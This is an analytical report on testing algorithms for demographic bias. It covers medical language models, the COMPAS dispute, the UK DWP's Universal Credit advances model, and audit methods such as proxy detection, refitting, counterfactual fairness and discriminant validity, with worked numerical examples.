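Most published tests in medicine find some bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that looked for gender bias, 15 of which found it. That share may overstate how common bias is across all models, since researchers who find none are less likely to publish. It also combines different measures of bias. In one of the reviewed studies, GPT-3.5 predicted death for about 57% of white patients and up to 62% of Black patients, which could reflect prejudice, real differences in mortality, or both.

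The direction of the bias also varies. The models Hofmann tested penalised a Black dialect, while Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black candidates. The studies used different models and tasks, and dialect may evoke stereotypes about class and education that a name or an alumni network on a strong résumé does not. An agency therefore cannot assume that a model with no racial gap when names signal race will have none when dialect does. It also cannot correct for bias by giving one group a fixed bonus, because that group may already have an advantage on another task.

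Even a single model can behave inconsistently. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on several clinical tasks. One, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but rated women's need for pain medication lower. Llama 3 did well on Rickman's care notes, but he cites another study that found more gender bias when the model summarised Wikipedia material.

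Hospitals have good reasons to keep trying these models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models for emergency triage coped better than conventional machine learning with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training set. Both problems are common in emergency departments, and a conventional score that fails because of them also harms patients. But the language models were still biased, as the paper's title indicates.

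Suppliers replace their models every few months, and most of the detailed results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have smaller gaps, or gaps in different places. A council that bought a summarising tool because of Rickman's results for Llama 3 would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. It could do this without access to source code or activations, because the test needs only the council's own notes and the tool's summaries, and Rickman has published the program that compares them.

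## Testing by comparing results across groups

An auditor can also test a conventional score without seeing its formula. The auditor needs records of whom the score flagged, what happened to them, and which group each person belonged to. COMPAS, the reoffending score in the Loomis case, became the standard example because two analyses of the same Florida records reached opposite conclusions.

### The COMPAS dispute

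ProPublica, an American newsroom, obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. For *Machine Bias* (2016), it looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a flag. Scaled to 1,000 defendants in each group, its counts come to this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
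|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and charged again | 370 | 206 |
| Flagged, but not charged again | 218 | 142 |
| Not flagged, but charged again | 144 | 188 |
| Not flagged, and not charged again | 268 | 464 |

Among people who faced no new charges, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones as higher risk. Among those who were charged again, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

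Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its flags were right about equally often for both groups. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to face new charges. If the score had exaggerated Black defendants' risk, their flags should have been wrong more often than white defendants' flags, but they were wrong slightly less often.

Both sides' figures were correct, but they divided the counts by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the score. Northpointe started with everyone the score had flagged and calculated what share did not reoffend. A judge is in Northpointe's position, because the judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure.

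### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom the target is true, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of unflagged people among those for whom the target is true.

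If 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 50%, 500 of them will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.35, the score flags 65% of those 500, or 325. With a PPV of 0.6, those 325 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags about 542 people, 217 of them mistakenly. Dividing 217 by the 500 people who will not reoffend gives a false positive rate of 43%.

If a second group has the same PPV and FNR but a lower base rate of 40%, the score flags 260 of the 400 future reoffenders and wrongly flags 173 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 29%. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who would not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

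Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% would break one of the other equalities. If its FNR stayed the same, 69% of its flags would have to be correct instead of 60%. Keeping the PPV the same would mean missing 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, so a better algorithm can reduce the conflict but not remove it.

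Someone therefore has to choose which measure to use, as Amsterdam did when it settled on the false positive share. It seems sensible to start with what a flag does to people. Mistaken flags matter most when a flag can keep someone in jail, but when it brings extra nursing, the people the score misses have the stronger complaint.

The formula also takes the base rate as given, but that rate is measured by new charges, which, like arrests, depend on policing as well as offending. If policing inflated the gap between the recorded base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal PPVs would be weaker evidence of fairness than they appear.

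### The outcome test

Northpointe's defence resembles a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for mortgage lending. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers it accepts should default less often than its other borrowers. In investigations, if searches or checks on one group prove justified less often than those on other groups, officials may be investigating that group on weaker evidence. The test is popular because it needs results only for the people an agency investigated, and agencies usually have those.

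The weakness of comparing results across groups is that the test uses averages, while discrimination means applying different thresholds to different groups. Suppose an agency checks everyone with at least a 20% chance of fraud. In one group, everyone above that threshold has a 25% chance, and in another, everyone above it has a 60% chance. Checks on the first group succeed less than half as often, although the agency applied the same threshold to both. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) analyse this problem in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*.

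Equal success rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose the agency checks 100 people from one group, each with a 30% chance of fraud, and 200 people from another, half with a 50% chance and half with a 10% chance. It finds fraud in 30% of checks on both groups, even though it checked people in the second group who had only a 10% chance of fraud and may have ignored people in the first who were just as risky.

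Even when a model uses one threshold for everyone, the same score may not mean the same risk in different groups. An agency can check this by comparing results for people from different groups with similar scores, especially those just above the threshold. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they get only the averages.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances shows how much an outsider can learn from those averages. In July 2025 DWP published two ratios for each group, covering the year to March 2025. One compares how often the model referred each group's requests to an official. The other compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that the official refused to pay. The last column below multiplies the two to give the relative rate at which each group's scored requests were referred and then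 refused.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
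| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The figure of 49.24 should be treated with caution because people over 65 made up 0.1% of the data. They can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, for instance through a younger partner.

#### Older claimants

The evidence against the model is clearest for people aged 45 and over. (Trendall puts the cut-off at 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group.) The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but officials upheld those referrals only 58% as often. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for these ages.

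Infra-marginality could account for part of the gap if older people's fraudulent requests are less blatant than younger people's. Honest older claimants would still bear the burden. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* noted that people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

#### Non-UK nationals and the young

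The results for non-UK nationals raise the same dispute as COMPAS. The model passes Northpointe's standard because the small difference in the accuracy of referrals was not statistically significant, but it almost certainly fails ProPublica's because honest non-UK nationals faced far more mistaken referrals. DWP's document is inconsistent about how accurate the referrals were. One passage calls the two groups' results "equivalent", but the conclusions list non-UK nationals among the groups whose referrals were less likely to be correct.

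The success rate also depends on the officials. They do not know that the model selected a request, but they can presumably see who made it. If they were more suspicious of foreign documents, they would wrongly refuse more non-UK nationals, and the model's referrals would look more accurate than they were.

Young claimants may have a similar complaint, although DWP is satisfied with their results. Let q be the share of correct referrals in the comparison group. If the model refers another group R times as often, and its referrals are correct k times as often, that group's rate of mistaken referrals is

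R × (1 − kq)/(1 − q)

times the comparison group's. When k is below 1, as it is for older claimants, the result is above R whatever the value of q. When k is above 1, q matters, and DWP has not published it.

DWP estimates that fraud and error took at most £60 million, or 7.5%, of the £800 million it paid in advances. The model's referrals are 2.9 times as likely to uncover fraud as a random sample, so if at most 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, at most 22% of referrals were right. With q at 0.22, people aged 16 to 24 faced about 1.6 times as many mistaken referrals as people aged 35 to 44. This ceiling on q is rough and could be some way off, because it applies a share of money to the number of requests. But q would have to be about two-thirds for the younger group's disadvantage to disappear.

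#### DWP's own standard

DWP's test differed from Becker's outcome test. DWP called a result "good" if both ratios pointed in the same direction, reasoning that a group with more fraud should have more referrals and more accurate ones. By that rule the model did well on couples, because it referred them slightly less often than single people and those referrals were less often correct.

Yet referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often as those of single people. If they had been equally accurate, the model could have caught the same fraud by referring couples a fifth as often as single people, instead of 83% as often. This gap in accuracy is one of the widest in the analysis, but the result counts as a success under DWP's rule. The same rule casts doubt on the results for non-UK nationals, even though their referrals were about as accurate as everyone else's, as one would expect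 from a well-calibrated model when base rates differ.

DWP used the four-fifths rule to decide whether a gap was large enough to matter. Under this rule, a gap is too small to be notable if the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25. This keeps analysts from investigating tiny differences in a large dataset, but applying the rule to each ratio separately doesn't account for gaps that occur together. For people aged 45 to 54, a 14% drop in accuracy falls within this range, even though the group also had 35% more referrals.

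DWP has data for a better test. The control cases it sends to officials include a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. If that sample is large enough, DWP could use it to estimate false positive and false negative rates for each group. According to the published description, DWP combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". But a sample that was half high-risk could not produce a ratio of 2.9, because the ratio could not exceed 2 even if officials found no fraud in the low-risk half. DWP presumably weighted the results, or sampled the same fraction of each kind of request.

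#### How the figures came out

The tables were published after several years of pressure. According to Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, the National Audit Office found in 2023 that bias tests before the model's launch had been "inconclusive". Big Brother Watch asked for DWP's assessment of the data risks and at first received nothing. It got a heavily redacted copy after the Information Commissioner intervened, and some of the redacted passages during a tribunal hearing.

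Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier fairness analysis, from February 2024, found significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic tested. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, but DWP had blacked out which groups did worse, so readers could not tell whether the model referred disabled people more or less often than others. The 2025 tables suggest that it referred them less often, at least if they had reported an illness.

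The model's public register entry, from December 2025, redacts, among other details, how often DWP uses it. Without that figure, outsiders can compare groups but cannot count the people affected. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the register takes its exemptions from freedom-of-information law but not the matching right to complain, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

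#### Savings and proportionality

How much disparity is justified depends partly on what the model achieves. Schofield's *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter from DWP's most senior civil servant to MPs, reports that the model saved under £5 million over three years. That comes to at most £714 for each refused request. Officials refused roughly 2,300 requests a year after a referral from the model, equal to less than 0.2% of the number of advances DWP paid. DWP did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

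Fraud in advances has fallen a great deal, though DWP credits this mostly to its other controls. The National Audit Office's 2020 report estimated that there were about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. DWP's latest estimate is between £0 and £60 million a year. But Schofield says that DWP has no formal programme of random checks on advances and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics, so nobody knows precisely how much fraud is left for the model to find.

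If the 22% ceiling is about right, 2,300 refusals a year imply at least 8,000 mistaken referrals. The harm to most of these people was modest. When the model referred a request and an official approved it, the median payment arrived one day later than for a request with no checks. A day can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money, though the harm is far less than families suffered in the Dutch childcare scandal. Selman argues that such small savings make it doubtful that the model is proportionate. DWP says it is, and that the alternative is to demand evidence from everybody.

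#### Developments in 2026

In 2025, DWP promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis to see whether the gaps for age and nationality had narrowed. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns that assessment. The Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September.

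The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its inquiry on 6 August without further action, concluding that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The published figures can't be used to check this conclusion because they group EU citizens with all other non-UK nationals. A separate ratio for EU citizens would have answered the question more directly than DWP's assurance to the IMA about the model's inputs.

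In its October answer to an MP, published by UK Parliament, DWP gave no results by group. It said it aims to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31 through its work on fraud, error and debt, partly by reviewing more existing claims. DWP is testing a model that chooses which claims to review, and staff make every decision in the trial, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that internal analyses of several pilot tools had already found disparities.

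An older DWP tool shows why trial results are not enough. It scores more than two million Housing Benefit recipients a year, using age and sex among other features, and refers the 400,000 with the highest scores to councils for a full review. In the pilot, 68% of high-risk claims involved an overpayment. Big Brother Watch found that in regular use only 34% of reviews changed the payment, and that almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount were reviewed over three years. In the largest councils, most reviews were of working-age men. Big Brother Watch concedes that these men may also have had the most errors, which can't be determined from the number of reviews alone.

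### When nobody recorded the group

DWP tested only one of the nine characteristics in the Equality Act, age. It had no usable data on race, sex, religion or the rest. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence that Trendall quotes, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". There are three main ways to fill such gaps in the data, and each can distort the result.

#### Surveys

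Universal Credit applicants can answer optional questions about their ethnicity and other characteristics. DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people give one, not counting "prefer not to say", and the response rate among claimants the model flagged was below that threshold. A low response rate can bias the results. If people who distrust the authorities are less likely to answer and are more common in one ethnic group, the answers will understate that group's share of referrals.

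Voluntary answers can be informative even when many people don't respond. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flagged claimants answer, and 150 of them belong to a minority. The minority's share of the flags is then between 15%, if none of the other 400 belong to it, and 55%, if all of them do. If the minority makes up 10% of all applicants, even the lower figure shows that the model flags its members disproportionately often. With 60 minority answers instead of 150, the range would be 6% to 46%, which includes 10%, so the agency couldn't tell whether the minority was overrepresented. It could then pick a few hundred flagged claimants at random and make a serious effort to reach each of them, which would probably be more informative than thousands of voluntary answers.

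#### Linked records

Another public body may already hold the missing information. Dutch population registers record where residents and their parents were born. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used this information to compare childcare benefit checks on parents of Dutch and foreign descent. A statistics office can match the records and return only group totals, so that the benefits agency never learns anyone's background.

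Matching fails more often for people who move a lot or whose names have several spellings, and both are more common among recent migrants. If the unmatched people are also flagged more often, leaving them out makes the gap look smaller. A register of birthplaces also doesn't help identify members of a minority whose families have lived in the country for generations.

#### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

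If no record exists, analysts can estimate ethnicity. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with the make-up of neighbourhoods. For ethnic group r, surname s and neighbourhood g,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every group r′. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a minority, and that 3 in every 1,000 members of the minority live in a certain neighbourhood, compared with 1 in 1,000 other people. For someone with that surname and address, the two products are 0.4 × 0.003 and 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.0012 and 0.0006. The probability that the person belongs to the minority is 0.0012 ÷ 0.0018, or 67%. The method assumes that within an ethnic group a surname carries no information about where someone lives.

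Errors in estimating ethnicity can bias an audit in either direction. A city that estimates ethnicity from addresses alone might count all 1,000 claimants in its northern district as minority, though only 700 are, and all 4,000 elsewhere as majority, though 400 of them are minority.

Suppose an audit counts everyone in one district as minority and everyone elsewhere as majority. If the model flags 20% of minority claimants and 10% of the others wherever they live, the true ratio of flag rates is 2. The audit finds a flag rate of 17% in the district and 11% elsewhere, a ratio of about 1.5, because each category contains some people from the other group. If the model instead uses only the address, flagging 20% of people in the district and 10% elsewhere, the audit finds a ratio of 2. The true ratio is then about 1.5, because the model flags 16.4% of the minority and 10.8% of the majority. An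 auditor who sees only the estimated ethnicities cannot tell whether the audit understates or overstates the disparity. Overstatement is a particular danger with risk scores, since they often use the same address data as the ethnicity estimate.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) found a way to limit the error that comes from estimating race. The US tax service does not record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. They kept the probabilities rather than assigning each taxpayer to a single category, and used them in two calculations, one that tends to understate a gap and one that tends to overstate it. They checked whether the conditions for this held using voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race. They found that the tax service audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the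 rate of everyone else. This range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity.

The method would be harder to use in Britain. Many Black Caribbean families share surnames such as Campbell and Williams with white families, so the estimate would depend mainly on the address. DWP says it could identify "no direct proxies" for characteristics other than age. Its data on advances are another difficulty, because some of the fraudulent requests will have been made in other people's names.

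## Testing the inputs and the model directly

A gap between groups does not show which features produced it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a feature linked to nationality causes DWP's extra referrals of non-UK nationals. An auditor with access to the features, or to the model itself, can look for the cause.

The imaginary city with 1,000 claimants is useful for trying out such tests because the right answer is known, and a good test should find a problem. The city's model uses only language, which predicts recorded violations solely because it reveals who is a migrant. Of the 200 migrants, 70% have a weak language score, compared with 10% of the other claimants.

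### Does a feature reveal the group?

In the simplest check, the auditor measures how closely each feature tracks group membership. This requires a list of people with their features and groups, but not the model. In the city, the correlation between a weak language score and being a migrant is 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mutual information measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another, and it also detects nonlinear relationships. Knowing someone's language score removes 29% of the uncertainty about whether they are a migrant.

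The auditor can also train a model to predict the group from the features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model using only language scores 0.80. Adding the district where most migrants live raises the score to 0.90, so this method can find proxies that combine several features.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) compared 312 facts from Americans' credit records with their race, age and sex, and with whether they later repaid their debts. None of the features in its own scoring model had a correlation above 0.1 with race or ethnicity, but several tracked age closely. Some facts about department store accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex but hardly predicted repayment. Features like these are unlikely to do much harm as proxies, because giving them weight barely improves a model's predictions. Screening for proxies is therefore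 more useful when it measures each feature's correlation with the outcome as well as with the group.

All of these measures describe a whole feature, so they can miss a few values that are very revealing. Suppose a model uses years of residence, and most of a city's refugees arrived six years ago. Someone with six years of residence is probably a refugee, while people with more or fewer years rarely are. Yet the correlation between years of residence and refugee status is close to zero, because refugees are in the middle of the range.

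*Now You See Me Now You Don't* simulated this situation with a group that made up 20% of the population. In one tenth of the feature's range, 83% of people belonged to the group. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, and using it to rank people by group scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Mutual information did detect the concentration, but it was less than half as high as for a feature that was equally revealing at one end of a steady trend.

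#### Finding the most revealing values

The paper's author, Nirek Sharma, proposes dividing each feature into regions, calculating the group's share of the people in each, and keeping the largest share. The feature counts as a proxy if that share is at least

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, meaning how many times more common a value must be among group members than among everyone else.

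In the city, π is 0.2 and a weak language score is seven times as common among migrants as among non-migrants, so migrants make up 64% of people with weak scores. If the auditor sets B at 5, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%, and the test flags the language score. If the auditor sets B at 19, the threshold is 3.8 ÷ 4.6, or 83%, and the language score passes.

The threshold depends on π so that small groups get the same protection as large ones. Under a fixed cut-off of 95%, a value would be flagged only if it were 19 times more common in a group than among everyone else when the group makes up half the population, but 614 times more common when the group makes up 3%. In US census data, with B at 19, the test flagged work in private households as a proxy for being female. Women held 94% of those jobs, although the correlation was only 0.09 because few people had them.

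The mathematics does not determine B. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation and suggests looking at how revealing already accepted features, such as credit scores, are. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks those features should not have been accepted. Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. A lender has an interest in keeping features that predict repayment.

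The choice of B can easily decide the result. In Californian data, the test flagged education as a proxy for belonging to a small racial category because people in that category made up at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, above the threshold of 28%. Sharma had set B at 3 to get that threshold, and setting it at 19 would have raised the threshold to 72%. An agency should therefore have to set B before it sees any results.

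Small regions can also make a feature fail when it has nothing to do with migration. If the auditor used such a feature to divide the city into 200 regions of five people, about 12 regions would contain at least three migrants by chance, and the feature would fail at B = 5. Sharma recommends allowing for this uncertainty, and excluded values shared by fewer than 30 people from the census results.

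A more serious weakness is that the test examines one feature at a time. In the city, language and district each pass the test when B is 19. But 92% of weak speakers in the district are migrants, above the 83% threshold, and a model that uses both features can identify that group.

Even a feature that reveals a person's group perfectly may have no effect on the score. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes a proxy from proxy discrimination, which generally also requires that the model use the proxy. An auditor has to examine the model to establish that it does.

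### Refitting the model with the protected characteristic

An auditor who has the training data, including each person's group, can next fit the model twice, first without the protected characteristic and then with it. If a feature was standing in for the group, its weight should fall once the characteristic is included.

This works well in the city, where adding migrant status cuts the weight on language from 8.4 percentage points to zero. In the omitted-variable formula, the weight falls from c + b·δ to c, so the drop, b·δ, is exactly the part of the weight that came from language acting as a proxy for migrant status.

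Fitting the model to one group at a time gives the same result. Among migrants, past investigators recorded violations for 30% of weak speakers and 30% of strong speakers, so a model trained only on migrants would give language no weight. The Federal Reserve used this idea to define a differential effect, which a feature has if its weight differs from the weight it would get in a "demographically neutral environment".

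Dropping a feature and refitting the model is quicker but less informative. When the Federal Reserve tried it, most groups' average scores moved by a point or less on a 100-point scale, because the remaining features were closely related to the one it had dropped. A small change is therefore weak evidence that a feature is harmless. Dropping the average age of a person's credit accounts had a larger effect. Among people with clean records, it raised average scores by 5.4 points for those under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants. The feature plainly relates to age, but it had also lowered the scores of immigrants, many of whom presumably had short American credit histories.

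#### What the test should be fitted to

Outside auditors rarely get the labels, so they may fit both regressions to the model's scores. In the city, this would miss the problem, because the score depends only on language and adding migrant status would change nothing. A regression on scores can show that a feature stands in for something else in the formula, but not why the feature has the weight it does.

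Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ran this kind of test on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. All the quotes, across 923 zip codes, were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with no accidents and a Toyota Camry. They first modeled prices using an official measure of each area's risk and whether the area was in Chicago. They then added a variable for whether most residents were non-white and checked how much the weight on risk changed. They took the approach from Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, which used data from an American scheme for profiling unemployed workers.

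They found that the usual formula for judging such a shift is wrong. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2·Cov(φ, φ′)

where φ and φ′ are the weights before and after adding the group. Auditors commonly leave out the last term, as if the two regressions came from separate data. But both use the same prices, so the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and most of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With the usual formula, none of the 34 shifts was statistically significant. The corrected formula cut the margin of error by 92% on average, and all 34 were.

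The finding about the formula is more secure than the finding about any one insurer. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 companies whose weight on risk had moved by more than 10%. They chose that threshold, and because the largest shift was 22%, a threshold of 25% would have flagged none. The data also describe neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and the insurance industry disputes that the official risk measure reflects each company's own costs. If that measure misses real differences in cost between areas, the weights would move even if the companies had priced risk correctly.

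Refitting cannot separate a feature from a group if the two coincide exactly, because no amount of data will then show which one mattered. Biased labels can also make the test misleading. If past investigators had been harsher on people who spoke the language poorly, whatever their background, they would have recorded more violations among them. Language would then keep its weight after the city added migrant status to the model, and that weight would pass the test as legitimate. When auditors have to estimate race, the estimates make differences between groups look smaller, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found with insurance premiums in North Carolina.

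### Changing one feature and rescoring

An auditor who can run the model can experiment on it directly, as Lighthouse Reports did with each of the 315 features in Rotterdam's model. Scoring everyone once as a man and once as a woman gives each person two scores that can differ only because of sex. The model passes if

P(flag | G = 1, C = c) = P(flag | G = 0, C = c)

where G is the changed feature and C stands for all the others, held at the same values c. Lighthouse Reports calls this controlled statistical parity. Simple statistical parity requires the model to flag real men and real women equally often, without holding anything else equal. A model can meet either condition and fail the other.

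Rescoring works on any model, however complicated, and needs no labels. It also separates a feature's own effect from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. This is how the journalists found that parenthood itself contributed little to the high scores of parents in Rotterdam.

The test's strength, holding other features fixed, becomes a weakness when those features cause the disparity. The model in the imaginary city has no field for migrant status, so changing a claimant from migrant to non-migrant doesn't change the score, and the model passes. Yet its average score is 22% for migrants and 17% for everyone else. The whole difference comes from language, which the test holds fixed.

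Lighthouse Reports partly avoided this problem by changing several features together, as in its comparison of migrant mothers with single Dutch men. This is more realistic than changing one field, but it depends on the journalists' judgement of which traits belong together.

#### Asking what else would have changed

Causal methods are meant to give that judgement a firmer basis. The auditor draws a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts it influences. In 2017, Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if a person would have received the same score had they belonged to another group, allowing for everything that group membership would have changed.

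To apply this to the city, suppose that being a migrant lowers people's language scores and that the rest of the score depends on their aptitude. The auditor keeps each migrant's aptitude the same, changes their status to non-migrant, works out the language score they would have had, and runs the model again. Among non-migrants, only the 10% with the least aptitude get a weak score. So of the 140 migrants with weak scores, the 20 with the least aptitude would still have one, while the other 120 would have a strong score and a risk estimate 8.4 points lower. Averaged over all 200 migrants, the reduction is 5 points, which is the gap that rescoring missed.

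The answer depends on which diagram the auditor uses. A different diagram might show that poor schooling in childhood made people both more likely to migrate and worse at language tests, while migration itself had no effect on language. Under that diagram, switching migrant status would not change anyone's language score, and the same model would pass. Both diagrams fit the city's records equally well, so the auditor has to choose between them using other evidence.

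Path-specific effects divide the influence of group membership among the routes it takes. Suppose another model adds 5 points for weak language skills and 4 for living in a particular district, and that being a migrant makes each of these 60 percentage points more likely. Migrants then score on average 3 points higher through language and 2.4 points higher through the district. If the city can show that poor language skills cause mistakes on forms, it might defend the 3 points and remove only the 2.4. Which route is acceptable is a legal and moral question that the calculation can't settle.

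It is also hard to say what switching someone's ethnicity means. An experimenter can easily change the name on a résumé, but it is much less clear what would stay the same about a person who had been born to other parents, in another neighbourhood, and treated differently all their life.

Xiang (2021) nevertheless argues that causal methods fit legal precedent better than checking whether a protected characteristic appears among the inputs. These methods would allow developers to use such characteristics to counteract effects tied to race, though she accepts that moving from correlation to causation is hard. A causal diagram at least gives an agency and its critics specific assumptions to argue about. It would be unwise to treat a pass as proof of fairness when a different arrow in the diagram would have changed the result.

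### Does the score predict the wrong thing?

Coston tests the finished score without needing to know its features or formula, but the auditor needs a lot of records showing each person's score, their group and what happened to them. The test is for discriminant validity, an idea from psychology. A depression questionnaire lacks it if the answers predict anxiety as well as they predict depression.

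The auditor first names one or more permissible outcomes, which the score may reasonably predict, and an impermissible one, such as race. Using a separate sample, the auditor converts the score into the best available probability of each outcome. Every person then gets a loss for each outcome, a number that is larger the less probability the score gave to what was actually true. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The score has discriminant validity if

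E[loss for impermissible outcome] > E[loss for permissible outcome]

for every permissible outcome, where E means the average over the population. The test assumes that this is false until the data show otherwise. A score that does not pass may have failed, or the sample may have been too small to tell.

In the imaginary city, claimants with a weak language score have a 64% chance of being migrants and a 25% chance of having a recorded violation. For claimants with a strong score, the chances are 8% and 16%. The average log loss over all 1,000 claimants is 0.36 for migrant status and 0.47 for violations. The score does not pass the test because it predicts migrant status better than it predicts recorded violations.

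#### The law school example

Coston tried the test on a model that used undergraduate grades and admission test scores to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three, it was the worst predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best predicted for only 2%, so the model passed for gender. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students, so the model did not pass for race.

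The result for race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93% of the students were white. If the score were a coin toss, the conversion step would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For every white student, the loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would look much better predicted for 93% of students even though a coin toss contains no information about them. Coston includes the conversion to stop differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but here it seems to create such a distortion.

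Another check in the paper supports the same conclusion. The model also failed to pass for high family income, which applied to about 8% of students, even though it could barely predict income. It scored 0.54 for income and 0.65 for final grades, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

That scale does not depend on how common an outcome is. The model scored 0.89 on it for race but only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict, which is better evidence that the admissions score contains a great deal of information about race. The evidence is much weaker for another version, which its developers had trained to hide race. That version also failed the test, but it scored 0.64 for race, close to its results for final grades and the bar exam. The test would probably be more reliable if it measured how far a score improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

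#### The limits in criminal justice

For COMPAS, Coston treated re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, and being under 25 or being Black as impermissible ones. The score failed the test for age. The same distortion may have contributed to this failure, since people under 25 were a minority of the defendants.

For race, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025, which had been tightened because the test was run for two characteristics. An appendix that does not apply this stricter cut-off lists the score as having passed. A result this close to the cut-off gives a court very little evidence either way.

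Even if COMPAS had clearly passed, the test would have shown only that it predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest depends on policing as well as offending. The data also leave out people who stayed in detention, a problem known as selective labels. Coston acknowledges these limits and does not endorse re-arrest as a target.

An auditor can choose a test according to the suspected fault and the records available:

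| Test | What the auditor needs | Failure it can find | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether a feature reveals the group | Features and group membership | A feature, or a narrow range of its values, that identifies a group | Features that reveal the group only in combination, if tested one at a time; features the model ignores |
| Refitting with the protected characteristic | Features, group membership and training labels | A feature that gained weight by standing in for the group | Biased labels; features that coincide with the group |
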